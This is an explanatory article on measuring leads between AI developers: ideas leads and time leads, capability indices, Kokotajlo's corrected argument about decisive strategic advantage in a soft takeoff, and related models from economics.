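# Measuring a lead in AI development: exclusive ideas and time to catch up

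## What does it mean to be ahead in AI development?

A lead in AI development is the advantage that one developer holds over another at a given date. Most developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese competitors including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Governments and forecasters try to measure the lead because it bears on who will build very powerful systems first and how long that developer would then have before others caught up. There is no agreed unit for it. A lead can be measured by what one developer knows that another does not, how much better its models do on tests, or how many months its rival would need to catch up. It can grow on one of these measures while shrinking on another.

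### Two rising curves

A lead in AI development can be measured as a gap in level or a gap in time. On a chart of capability against date, the leader's models form a rising curve, and the follower's models form another below it. The vertical distance between the curves at today's date is the gap in level, which is how much more the leader's best model can do. The horizontal distance between them at a given level of capability is the gap in time, which is how many months after the leader the follower reaches that level.

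For example, DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. It scores 149.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI and explained below. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro a day earlier, and it scores 161.7, higher than any model before it, which makes the vertical distance 12.5 points. The upper curve first passed 149.2 on 7 August 2025 with GPT-5, which scores 150. V4 Pro came out about eight and a half months later, and that is the horizontal distance. It is a little more than the average of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023.

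The upper curve in this example is the frontier, the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. Analysts usually draw it from released models, since outsiders can rarely test unreleased ones. The company at the frontier changes over time. Google DeepMind set the record in November 2025, and Anthropic set it in June 2026. V4 Pro, on the lower curve, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-5.5 Pro is closed, which means customers send requests to a company's servers and don't get a copy of the model.

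The horizontal line can also run forwards, from GPT-5.5 Pro to the date when DeepSeek reaches the same score, 161.7. Nobody could measure that distance in April 2026, because DeepSeek had not reached that score yet.

The number of months that a capability gap represents depends on how fast models are improving. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while the best models without that step gained 6 points a year. A follower that trails by 7 points is six months behind at the faster rate and fourteen months behind at the slower one.

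### Ideas, computing power and trained models

The capability shown on such a chart results from work that mostly happens out of sight, including the search for better ways to build models. An "idea" here is know-how that makes an AI system better or cheaper. It may be a training method, such as rewarding a model for correct final answers so that it learns to reason towards them. It may be an architecture, the internal design of the model. One example from Epoch AI's records is Alibaba's Qwen3, a "mixture of experts" model. The version released in July 2025 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them at any one step, which saves a great deal of calculation. An idea may also be a data recipe, a finding about which texts to train on, in what proportions and in what order.

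Computing power consists of chips and the electricity to run them. A chip that is busy with one company's training run is not available for another's, whereas many companies can use the same idea at once. Once an idea has leaked, the company that had it cannot make it exclusive again.

A trained model is a third kind of asset, produced from ideas, data and computing power. Someone who copies the model's parameter file gets its abilities but not necessarily the methods used to train it. An engineer who changes employers may know those methods but will still need chips, data and some months of work to produce a model.

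The size of a training run is a poor guide to who has the better model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about a hundred times the figure for the Qwen3 version released the same month, yet the two models scored within two ECI points of each other. Better ideas at Alibaba may explain some of this, as may tuning to the tests or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is not possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

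A hoarded idea is a discovery that a developer keeps secret, so others can get it only by leak, theft or rediscovery. The ideas lead is how many more useful ideas the leader has access to than a rival because of hoarding. If both sides hoard, the lead is the difference between the number of useful ideas each keeps secret. A published method doesn't add to the lead, however valuable it is, since both sides can use it. The definition counts all ideas equally even though they differ in importance, so a leader with two major secrets could be better off than one with fifty minor ones.

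### How many tests become one score

Outsiders rarely see a company's ideas, but they can test its models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of difficult science questions, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of problems in real software. A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models over several years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the good models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. A harder test cannot distinguish older models, because they all score near zero. A direct comparison also requires that both models took the same test, and often they did not.

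Schools have the same difficulty with pupils who sit different exams, and educational testing handles it with a statistical method called item response theory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, applies a version of this method to AI. In CAISI (2026), models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. A student who gets hard questions right is probably able, and a question that able students get wrong is probably hard. The method estimates ability and difficulty together by searching for the values that best reproduce the whole table of results.

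Researchers can compare models without testing every model on every benchmark. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C were both tested on a hard one, then B's results connect A with C. Ho and colleagues covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

ECI grew out of that work, and it now combines 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. A model needs results on at least four of them to receive a score. The formula at the centre of Epoch AI's *Methodology* links three numbers, the capability of the model and the difficulty and slope of the benchmark:

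expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability, and the slope determines how quickly it changes around that midpoint. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points for its expected score to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points. A benchmark with a steeper slope is better at separating models of similar capability, but only over a narrower range of the scale.

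The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models' scores are therefore informative. Epoch AI intends a step of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When ECI launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a set rate of success.

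The score gap is the difference between two developers' capability scores on the same date, shown as the vertical distance on the chart. Its size depends on the scale used. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On ECI, the same two models are about 9 points apart. These numbers cannot be compared, but both scales place V4 Pro close to GPT-5, a model about eight months older, so they roughly agree when the gap is measured in months. This is one reason analysts like to convert scores into time. Ho and colleagues did this using the frontier's rate of improvement. On their own scale, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the companies behind those models were probably a few months apart.

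Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number simplifies a model's capabilities. In their data, Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on images. A developer can thus be ahead in programming and behind in another area without either showing in its overall score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may even score low on ECI while excelling in its own field.

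The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older. CAISI committed in advance to a set of benchmarks, some of them not public, and estimated the gap at eight months. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more than others. If so, public scores understate their gap to the frontier. The gap may also be understated because the leading companies do not always release their best model, as Epoch AI points out in its comparison of open and closed models.

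### Time, and what may depend on it

The time lead, also called the clock-time lead, is how long a rival would need, in calendar time, to reach the leader's present position. On the chart, it is the horizontal line that runs forwards, into the part nobody has seen yet. The gap between two past release dates is easier to establish and may be a fair guide to the time lead, but it is a different measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of what happens when developers hold back open-weight models, distinguishes this kind of release-date lag from the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute.

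Much of the interest in measuring a lead comes from scenarios in which AI progress becomes very fast. A soft takeoff is a transition to advanced AI that is fast but continuous, spread over years and many projects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow transition could give competitors time to catch up, and that it makes a world with many powerful actors more likely. The opposite worry is that one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. The distinction between an ideas lead and a time lead comes from a dispute over whether a soft takeoff could still give one actor such an advantage.

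### A leader 90 ideas ahead

Suppose a leader has access to 290 useful ideas and its rival to 200. The 200 are public, the leader keeps the other 90 secret, and every idea is worth the same. The leader is then 90 ideas ahead. How far ahead it is in time also depends on how fast the rival learns.

If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it will need three years to reach 290. At 90 a year it will need one year, and at 360 a year three months. The time lead is how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. The leader will have moved on by then, perhaps a long way, so the rival may still be behind.

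The rival's pace may also change. If it gains 30 ideas in the first year and, with better tools, 60 in the second, it will reach 290 after two years, not the three that a forecast based on its current pace would give. Or the rival may hire a few of the leader's engineers and learn 60 of the secrets in a week. That would cut the ideas lead to 30, leaving the rival only a year behind even at its original pace of 30 ideas a year.

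## Where did the distinction come from?

The distinction comes from a correction that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in January 2021. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he had argued that one AI project could become powerful enough to take over the world even if progress was continuous and many projects took part. In making that argument, he had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time.

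His argument belongs to a longer dispute about how suddenly AI might overtake everyone. From 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everything else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. At that speed rivals would have no time to respond, so it would hardly matter how anyone measured the lead.

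By 2019 people often told Kokotajlo that this picture was unrealistic. They said progress would look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects that trade with and steal from one another, so that nobody gets far ahead. They tended to cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He used the term to mean only the ability to take over, which a cautious or ethical project might never use.

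### From 30 years to a few months

Kokotajlo's argument starts with wars between countries. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. To make this precise, he borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a player who is 400 points stronger wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. At sea, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. A country 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have beaten all of them.

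He then assumed that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. At 10 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years would be enough instead of 30. At 100 times the pace, the lead needed would be 0.3 years, or less than four months.

The 30-year figure is a guess, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian. One reader objected that Germany in 1939 depended on supplies, especially fuel, that the world of 1910 could not have provided. Kokotajlo acknowledged that this might be right. Another reader pointed out that the figure is based on large countries. An AI company is a tiny fraction of the world economy and might need a much longer lead.

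The argument also requires a project with such a lead. Kokotajlo thought leads of 0.3 to 3 years were reasonably common in technology and plausible in AI research. Epoch AI later found an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, which falls within this range, although it is a gap between past release dates.

Finally, the project has to keep its lead for a few years while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo gave several reasons to think it could. He argued that leaks and spying would become only a little more frequent, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors and parent companies were willing to wait. DeepMind had never made a profit by 2019 and, by his account,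 was losing about a billion dollars a year.

England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a company has a better chance, because it can prevent leaks much more easily than a whole economy can and would only have to do so for a few years.

Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in which the leading companies, backed by huge investments or government money, stop publishing. They still use public research but keep their own discoveries secret. The leader begins a year ahead, but by the middle of the transition spying, sales and leaks have cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, as he assumed, they correspond to only 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach the 30-year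 mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### A model of hoarding

A common objection was that a project could only outrun the world by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered it with a simple model in which each research project discovers ideas at its own rate and chooses whether to share or hoard each one. Each project can thus use all the shared ideas plus its own secrets.

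Suppose ten projects each find ten ideas a year. Nine publish everything and one publishes nothing. The secretive project gains 100 new ideas a year, and each of the others gains 90. It pulls ahead by ten ideas a year even though it makes only a tenth of the discoveries, so it doesn't have to discover more than all the others combined.

At a constant pace, the secretive project's time lead grows as well. After nine years it is 90 ideas ahead, and each of the other projects needs a year to gain that many. The mistake may have been easy to miss because the two measures rise together as long as no project speeds up, whereas in a takeoff, by definition, all of them speed up.

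In 2019 Kokotajlo wrote that a project should innovate faster when it has more ideas to work with, and he expected this to widen the leader's gap very quickly. He mentioned this speed-up only as a refinement and left it out of the model. In 2021 he added it, making a project's rate of progress proportional to the number of ideas it can access, so a project with twice as many ideas finds new ones twice as fast.

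### Two cars on a ramp

The correction measures a lead both by the number of ideas the leader hoards and by the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current stock of ideas. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a lead of a given number of years requires ten times as many hoarded ideas.

Kokotajlo first considered what happens when every project hoards everything. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones faster and its ideas lead grows. Its rival goes through the same stages at the same speed, but later, so the time lead stays fixed. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the gap between them grows from about 14 metres when the second car sets off to about 77 metres when the first reaches 30 metres per second. The second car still passes every point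 three seconds after the first.

In practice, projects share some of their ideas and learn a lot from others. Kokotajlo therefore supposed that the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. In the analogy, 90% of the first car's acceleration now comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly. But both cars are soon going much faster, so either one covers that distance in very little time.

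To apply the model to the earlier example of a leader with 290 ideas and a rival with 200, suppose the rival initially gains 30 ideas a year. Both projects find ideas in proportion to the number they can access, and both keep what they find. All their other new ideas come from public research. The table compares the start with a later point, when the leader has ten times as many ideas and is gaining them ten times as fast.

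| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself | Ideas lead at the start | Ideas lead at ten times the pace | Time lead at the start | Time lead at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 900 | about 2½ years | about 2½ years |
| 30% | 90 | 180 | about 2½ years | about 6 months |
| 10% | 90 | 113 | about 2½ years | about 4 months |

With no new public ideas, the ideas lead grows tenfold and the time lead doesn't change. When nine in ten of the leader's new ideas are public, its ideas lead grows by about a quarter, but most of its time lead disappears. The rival catches up sooner because public research now supplies ideas ten times as fast, even though nobody has stolen anything and the rival is no better at research than before.

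### What Kokotajlo withdrew and what he kept

Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years. He had made it because the factors he weighed seemed, on balance, to favour the leader. Spies and defectors shorten a lead, and so does the income a project gives up by refusing to sell its innovations. But the leader benefits from its secrets and attracts talent and money more easily. It may also lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors, or improve its product with data from a growing number of users. In 2021 he added the general speed-up of progress to the factors that shorten a lead, and judged that the factors favouring the leader would have to be very strong to overcome it.

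He now thought it would be very hard for a project that produces only a small part of the general progress to hold a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff. He compared it to turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

Readers had criticized the same claim in 2019. Christiano, for one, argued that a project that refuses to trade would fall behind in money and computing power. But as far as Kokotajlo could tell, nobody had noticed that he was mixing up two measures.

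He still held that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that such leads are reasonably common. These claims support his conclusion only if the lead also lasts, and he said that his original argument was wrong. He did not rule out a decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff, but he came to think it becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects.

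One exception he considered was a very uneven takeoff. If a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a takeover. The table supports this only modestly. A leader that finds 30% of its new ideas itself ends up about six months ahead, compared with four months for one that finds 10%. Whether two extra months would matter depends on how long a lead a takeover requires, and on whether power depends on the time lead at all, which Kokotajlo had assumed but later doubted.

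He also still believed that leaks and spying would speed up less than AI research. This would help a leader keep more of its discoveries secret than industrial countries ever could, so he still expected a decisive strategic advantage to be more likely than in the past. He was unsure whether this greater secrecy would outweigh the shorter time lead.

### Older versions in economics

Kokotajlo's correction appears to be the first time anyone applied this distinction to AI developers. Economists had already been comparing gaps in level with gaps in time for decades, in work on farming, trade and wages.

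In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) wanted to explain how education helps new techniques spread. They noted that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt innovations earlier, and built two models of the delay in adoption. In one, the technology in common use trails the best available by a number of years that depends only on how educated the adopters are. If technology advances faster, the same delay in years means a larger gap in the level of technology.

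Their other model is closer to the case of the wind. In it, practice improves at a rate that depends on education and on how far practice is below the best available technology. The gap eventually settles at a constant percentage, which is larger when technology advances faster. Suppose practice improves each year by a tenth of the gap. If the best technology improves by 2% a year, it ends up 20% above practice, and practice is about nine years behind. If it improves by 10% a year, it ends up 100% above practice, but practice is only about seven years behind. Nelson and Phelps did not convert the gap into years, but doing so produces the pattern that Kokotajlo described, with a larger lead in level and a shorter one in time.

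*A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) counts products, much as the hoarding model counts ideas. A rich North invents new products and is at first the only place that can make them. A poorer South learns to make some of them each year. If the South learns to make a tenth of the North's exclusive products every year, a new product stays exclusive for ten years on average. Faster invention gives the North more exclusive products at any one time but doesn't lengthen this delay. The result resembles the case of the two cars without wind, although the mechanism is different.

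Sicherl (1987), *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, gives the most general treatment. Sicherl proposed that statisticians report gaps between groups, regions or countries in years as well as in percentages. In one example, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's. Men had already reached women's 1976 wage in 1969, so women were also seven years behind. He showed that under steady growth, the gap in years for a given percentage gap is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so it halves if both wages grow twice as fast.

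Sicherl also separated the delay already observed from the delay still to come. In another of his illustrations, men had earned women's current wage 12 years earlier, but women would need only 10 years to reach men's current wage. The 10-year figure is a projection, so it would change if women's wages grew faster or slower than assumed.

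## How do the two measures relate when progress speeds up?

If the follower's pace is steady, the relation between the two measures is a simple division:

T = G / r

T is the time lead in years, G is the ideas lead, and r is the number of useful ideas the follower gains in a year, whether it discovers them, reads about them or copies them. The earlier follower is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year, so T is 90/30, or three years.

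Suppose progress becomes ten times as fast, so the follower gains 300 ideas a year. Over the same period, the leader's secrets grow from 90 to 120. The leader is now further ahead in ideas, but T has dropped from three years to 0.4 years, or about five months. The leader would need 900 secrets to stay three years ahead. In general, T falls whenever r grows proportionally faster than G.

This arithmetic doesn't determine how much G will grow when r does. That depends mostly on what causes the speed-up and how the follower gets its ideas.

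The division also assumes that the follower's pace stays the same until it catches up. If r grows at a continuous rate of g a year, the follower's gains after T years add up to r × (e^(gT) − 1) / g. It has caught up when this sum equals G, which gives

T = ln(1 + g × G / r) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower is 90 ideas behind and its pace starts at 30 a year and doubles every year, g is 0.69 and T is 1.6 years. Simple division gives three years, nearly twice as long. The same correction explains why the rival with 200 ideas was three years behind at a steady pace but only about two and a half years behind when its pace rose with its stock of ideas.

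### When every developer keeps its ideas secret

If nobody publishes anything, each developer's number of ideas, N, follows this equation in Kokotajlo's corrected model:

dN/dt = kN

where dN/dt is the rate at which N grows and k is a constant, the same for both developers. N then grows exponentially. If the follower started τ years after the leader, it always has as many ideas as the leader had τ years earlier. The ideas lead is the follower's own stock multiplied by a fixed number:

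G = N(follower) × (e^(kτ) − 1)

When both stocks of ideas grow exponentially at the same rate, the ideas lead G also grows exponentially, while the time lead stays at τ. For example, suppose both stocks double every year and the leader has 200 ideas when the follower has 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The ideas lead has grown from 100 to 800, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current position.

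This works whether or not growth is exponential, as long as each developer's speed depends only on its own stock of ideas, and in the same way for both. The follower then follows the same curve as the leader, but later.

An extreme example comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about national economies after AI can do all cognitive and physical work. In its simplest version countries neither trade nor copy one another, and output follows

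Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. A bigger economy grows at a higher percentage rate under this equation, so the leader's share of world output approaches 100%. Take two economies with outputs of 2 and 1 and let k be 0.1. The smaller one needs five years to reach 2. Four years later the outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the leader is six times as large as its rival, up from twice as large. But the smaller economy still needs five years to reach 10. An observer who tracked only the time lead would see no change at all. The equation can't hold for long, since the leader's output becomes infinite after five years.

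Forethought doubts that countries would stay so separate. If they trade, the trading bloc becomes the relevant unit, and a country with 25% of world output couldn't outgrow the other 75%. Followers in AI could likewise pool their discoveries. Each would then have more to work with than the leader had at the same stage, and would reach the leader's position in less than τ years.

The time lead also changes if the follower's stock grows more slowly than the leader's. Let k(L) be the leader's growth rate and k(F) the follower's, and let T₀ be the time lead at the start. After t years the time lead is

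T = T₀ + (k(L) / k(F) − 1) × t

If the leader's stock of ideas doubles every 12 months and the follower's every 15, the time lead grows by three months every year. A leader with twice as many ideas as the follower starts 15 months ahead and is 27 months ahead four years later. A modest but lasting difference in growth rates is enough to make both measures rise. The research organisation RAND has modelled this kind of divergence between competing blocs. In some of its scenarios, advanced AI speeds up further AI progress, and the followers eventually can't catch up through policy changes or market competition alone.

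### When the speed-up reaches everyone on the same day

The time lead doesn't stay constant if the speed-up comes from outside and reaches both developers on the same date. With exponential growth, the follower needs

T = ln(N(leader) / N(follower)) / k

years to reach the leader's present stock. Return to the developers with 200 and 100 ideas, one year apart. On 1 January another company starts to sell a tool that makes everyone's research ten times as fast, so k is ten times as large. The leader still has 100 more ideas than the follower that morning. But the follower's stock now doubles in a tenth of a year, and the time lead has dropped from a year to about five weeks.

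Now suppose the leader invented the tool when it reached 200 ideas and kept it secret. The follower continues at the old pace and invents the same tool a year later, when it also reaches 200 ideas. By then the leader's stock has doubled ten times, to 204,800. The time lead is still one year, but the ideas lead has grown from 100 to 204,600. Although these numbers are unrealistically large, the example shows how much the effect of a speed-up depends on who has the tool. The same tenfold speed-up removes nine-tenths of the time lead if both sides get the tool at once, but none of it if each has to invent the tool independently.

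Real causes of faster progress lie in between. A new generation of chips may reach several developers within months. A company's best model for writing and testing code may help its own researchers for a while before customers can use it. In that case the follower gets the benefit later than the leader did, but sooner than it could have built such a model itself, so the time lead shrinks by less than the full factor.

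Another Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates how fast progress would become once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent rate would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Averaging thirty times the recent rate over a year would take a major paradigm shift. The study stresses that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

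If every developer got AI systems that speed up AI progress on the same day, a one-year lead would shrink to four months if progress became three times as fast, and to about five weeks if it became ten times as fast. If only the leader had them, it would make three or ten years' worth of progress at the old pace before a rival one year behind began to speed up. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree sharply about what will happen to a lead.

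### When the follower learns from the leader

Followers seldom work alone. They read papers, hire people and study the leader's products, and they have more to learn the further behind they are. Nelson and Phelps had a similar reason for their second model of how techniques spread. They thought it unreasonable that the delay before people adopt new techniques should be the same however profitable those techniques are. In that model,

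dA/dt = φ(F − A)

where A is the level the follower has reached, F is the frontier and φ is the rate at which the follower closes the gap between them. Nelson and Phelps made φ depend on education, but for an AI developer it would depend on how quickly the leader's ideas get out. The frontier grows at a constant rate λ, and the follower has no influence on it.

The follower's growth rate settles at λ too. If the follower grows faster than the frontier, the gap narrows, which leaves less to learn and slows the follower down. If it grows more slowly, the gap widens and it speeds up. At the balance point λA = φ(F − A), so

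(F − A) / A = λ / φ

The frontier is then 1 + λ/φ times the follower's level. Both grow at the rate λ, so the follower reaches the present frontier after

T = ln(1 + λ/φ) / λ

years. The table shows what happens when φ is 1 a year and only the frontier's growth rate changes.

| Frontier's growth rate λ (per year) | Gap, as a share of the follower's level | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.95 years |
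| 1 | 100% | 0.69 years |
| 10 | 1,000% | 0.24 years |

From the first row to the last, the relative gap grows a hundredfold and the time lead falls by three-quarters. The last row is far beyond anything likely, because the frontier would rise about 22,000-fold in a year. The first two rows are closer to what people expect. Between them, progress becomes ten times as fast, but the time lead falls by only about a quarter. A follower that learns in this way is never more than 1/φ behind (one year here), however slowly or quickly the frontier moves.

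These values apply once the gap has had time to settle, and the time lead changes less smoothly before then. If the frontier's growth rate jumps from 0.1 to 1 overnight, the gap is at first still only 10%, and the follower has fast-growing new material to learn from, so it needs about four months to cover the gap instead of eleven. The gap then widens, and the time lead climbs back to about eight months within a year or so. Someone who measured the lead soon after the jump would conclude that it was vanishing, even though about half of the loss was temporary.

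The lasting part of the loss in the time lead comes from continued acceleration. If the frontier went from 30 new ideas a year to 300 and stayed there, the time lead would dip and eventually return to one year. The ideas lead would by then be ten times as large. In the first example, the leader's secrets grew by only a third while the follower's pace rose tenfold. The ideas lead grows more here because φ is fixed. The follower still takes as long to learn what the leader knows, so faster discovery leaves it with more ideas to learn. If φ rose tenfold along with the growth rate, the relative gap would stay the same and the time lead would fall to a tenth of its original length.

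The important question is therefore how large φ is. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would keep φ low and preserve much of the time lead. But AI tools might help followers reproduce a rival's methods, which would raise φ. Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple" and suggested that the spread of a technique might depend on both its profitability and its age. A follower affected by both would fall somewhere between a fixed delay and the values in the table.

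*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses the same kind of equation to describe a country that imports AI technology because it can't or won't build its own. Some evidence also suggests that developers close gaps faster where the gaps are larger. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares developers' results by category on LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged behind their competitors, though they kept some of their particular strengths. This fits the equation, but it doesn't show that they learned from the leader, because a company that is weak in mathematics may simply decide to spend more on it.

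### When the leader stops

The formulas for a follower that learns from the frontier assume that the frontier keeps moving. If the leader stops, the amount left to copy shrinks as the follower catches up, so a follower with no research of its own would approach the leader's position more and more slowly and never quite reach it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the follower's own research to the equation. Gan's subject is a pause in AI development, and the model uses an index of capability, but the algebra also works for ideas. Let the follower find a ideas a year itself and close a share δ of the gap each year by copying. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG, and the follower catches up after

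T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

years. Without any copying, this reduces to G / a, the simple division at the start. To see what copying does, take the follower that is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year, and suppose that it finds only 6 of those itself and copies the other 24. Division gives three years. The formula gives about six, because by the time 45 ideas remain, copying brings in only 12 a year.

A leader might also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, if the leader advances at a steady pace v, the gap moves towards

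G = (v − a) / δ

If v is lower than a, this is negative and the follower eventually overtakes. A leader therefore has to progress at least as fast as its follower does through its own research to stay ahead indefinitely. It doesn't have to match the follower's total pace, because the follower's progress from copying falls to zero as the gap closes.

Gan also shows how a time lead can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. In his scenario both countries pause, with the follower six months behind, but their stocks of chips continue to double every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waited a year, it would then need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. G stays constant throughout, but the follower catches up faster because its capacity to do research has grown. The starting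 values of six and 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate any real country's lead.

### Leads counted in doublings

Many measures of AI progress grow roughly exponentially, so analysts often describe them by a doubling time. A lead can then be a factor, which says how many times the follower's level the leader has reached. If D is the doubling time,

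factor = 2^(T / D)

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, a developer with a six-month lead has systems that can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same lead corresponds to a factor of 2.8. Predicting that a six-month lead will persist through such a speed-up therefore also means predicting that the gap in what the two developers' systems can do will widen. If the factor stayed at 1.8, the lead would shrink to about three and a half months.

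Which of these guesses is better depends on the cause of the speed-up. New chips that reach both developers together cut the months needed to catch up and at first leave the factor unchanged. If each developer speeds up only once it reaches a certain level, the months stay the same and the factor rises. If the follower learns from the leader at a fixed rate, the months fall and the factor rises, as the table for φ = 1 shows. The factor there is 1.1 in the first row, 2 in the second and 11 in the last.

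A score gap can also be converted into months. When the Epoch Capabilities Index launched, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 10-point gap is two doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months and eight months if it doubles every four.

The factor also depends on which quantity is doubling. If computing power doubles every six months and task length every four months, a developer six months ahead is one doubling ahead in computing power and one and a half doublings ahead in task length. A lead of "one doubling" therefore means little unless we know which quantity is doubling and how long it takes to double.

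### If ideas become harder to find

Most of these examples treat the thousandth idea as no harder to find than the tenth. Economists have good reason to doubt this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors that steady growth takes ever more research effort. They begin with a model by the economist Charles Jones, which in simplified form is

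dA/dt = E × A^q

Here A is the stock of know-how, measured by how little computing power a given level of AI performance requires. E is the contribution of research effort, and q describes how existing know-how affects further discovery. At constant effort, A's percentage growth rate falls if q is below 1, stays constant if q is 1, and rises if q is above 1. Economists describe the case where q is below 1 as ideas becoming harder to find.

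The table applies this to a leader and a follower that both hoard everything. They put in the same constant effort, but the follower starts one year later. The years count from the leader's start, and the figures treat A as a number of ideas.

| q | Leader and follower after 2 years | Leader and follower after 10 years | Ideas lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 141 and 100 | 316 and 300 | falls from 41 to 16 |
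| 0 | 200 and 100 | 1,000 and 900 | stays at 100 |
| 0.5 | 400 and 100 | 10,000 and 8,100 | rises from 300 to 1,900 |
| 1 | 400 and 200 | 102,400 and 51,200 | rises from 200 to 51,200 |

The time lead is one year in every row because the follower always retraces the leader's curve. Harder ideas slow both developers equally at each stage, so they leave the time lead unchanged, but they do change the ideas lead, which may even shrink. They also reduce the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's, which falls from four to about 1.2 when q is 0.5.

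Raman and colleagues reach a related result for leaderboards. In their model, diminishing returns to investment can bring developers' performance closer together, and their data show an increasingly crowded frontier. The gap in performance may therefore be small even though the time lead hasn't changed.

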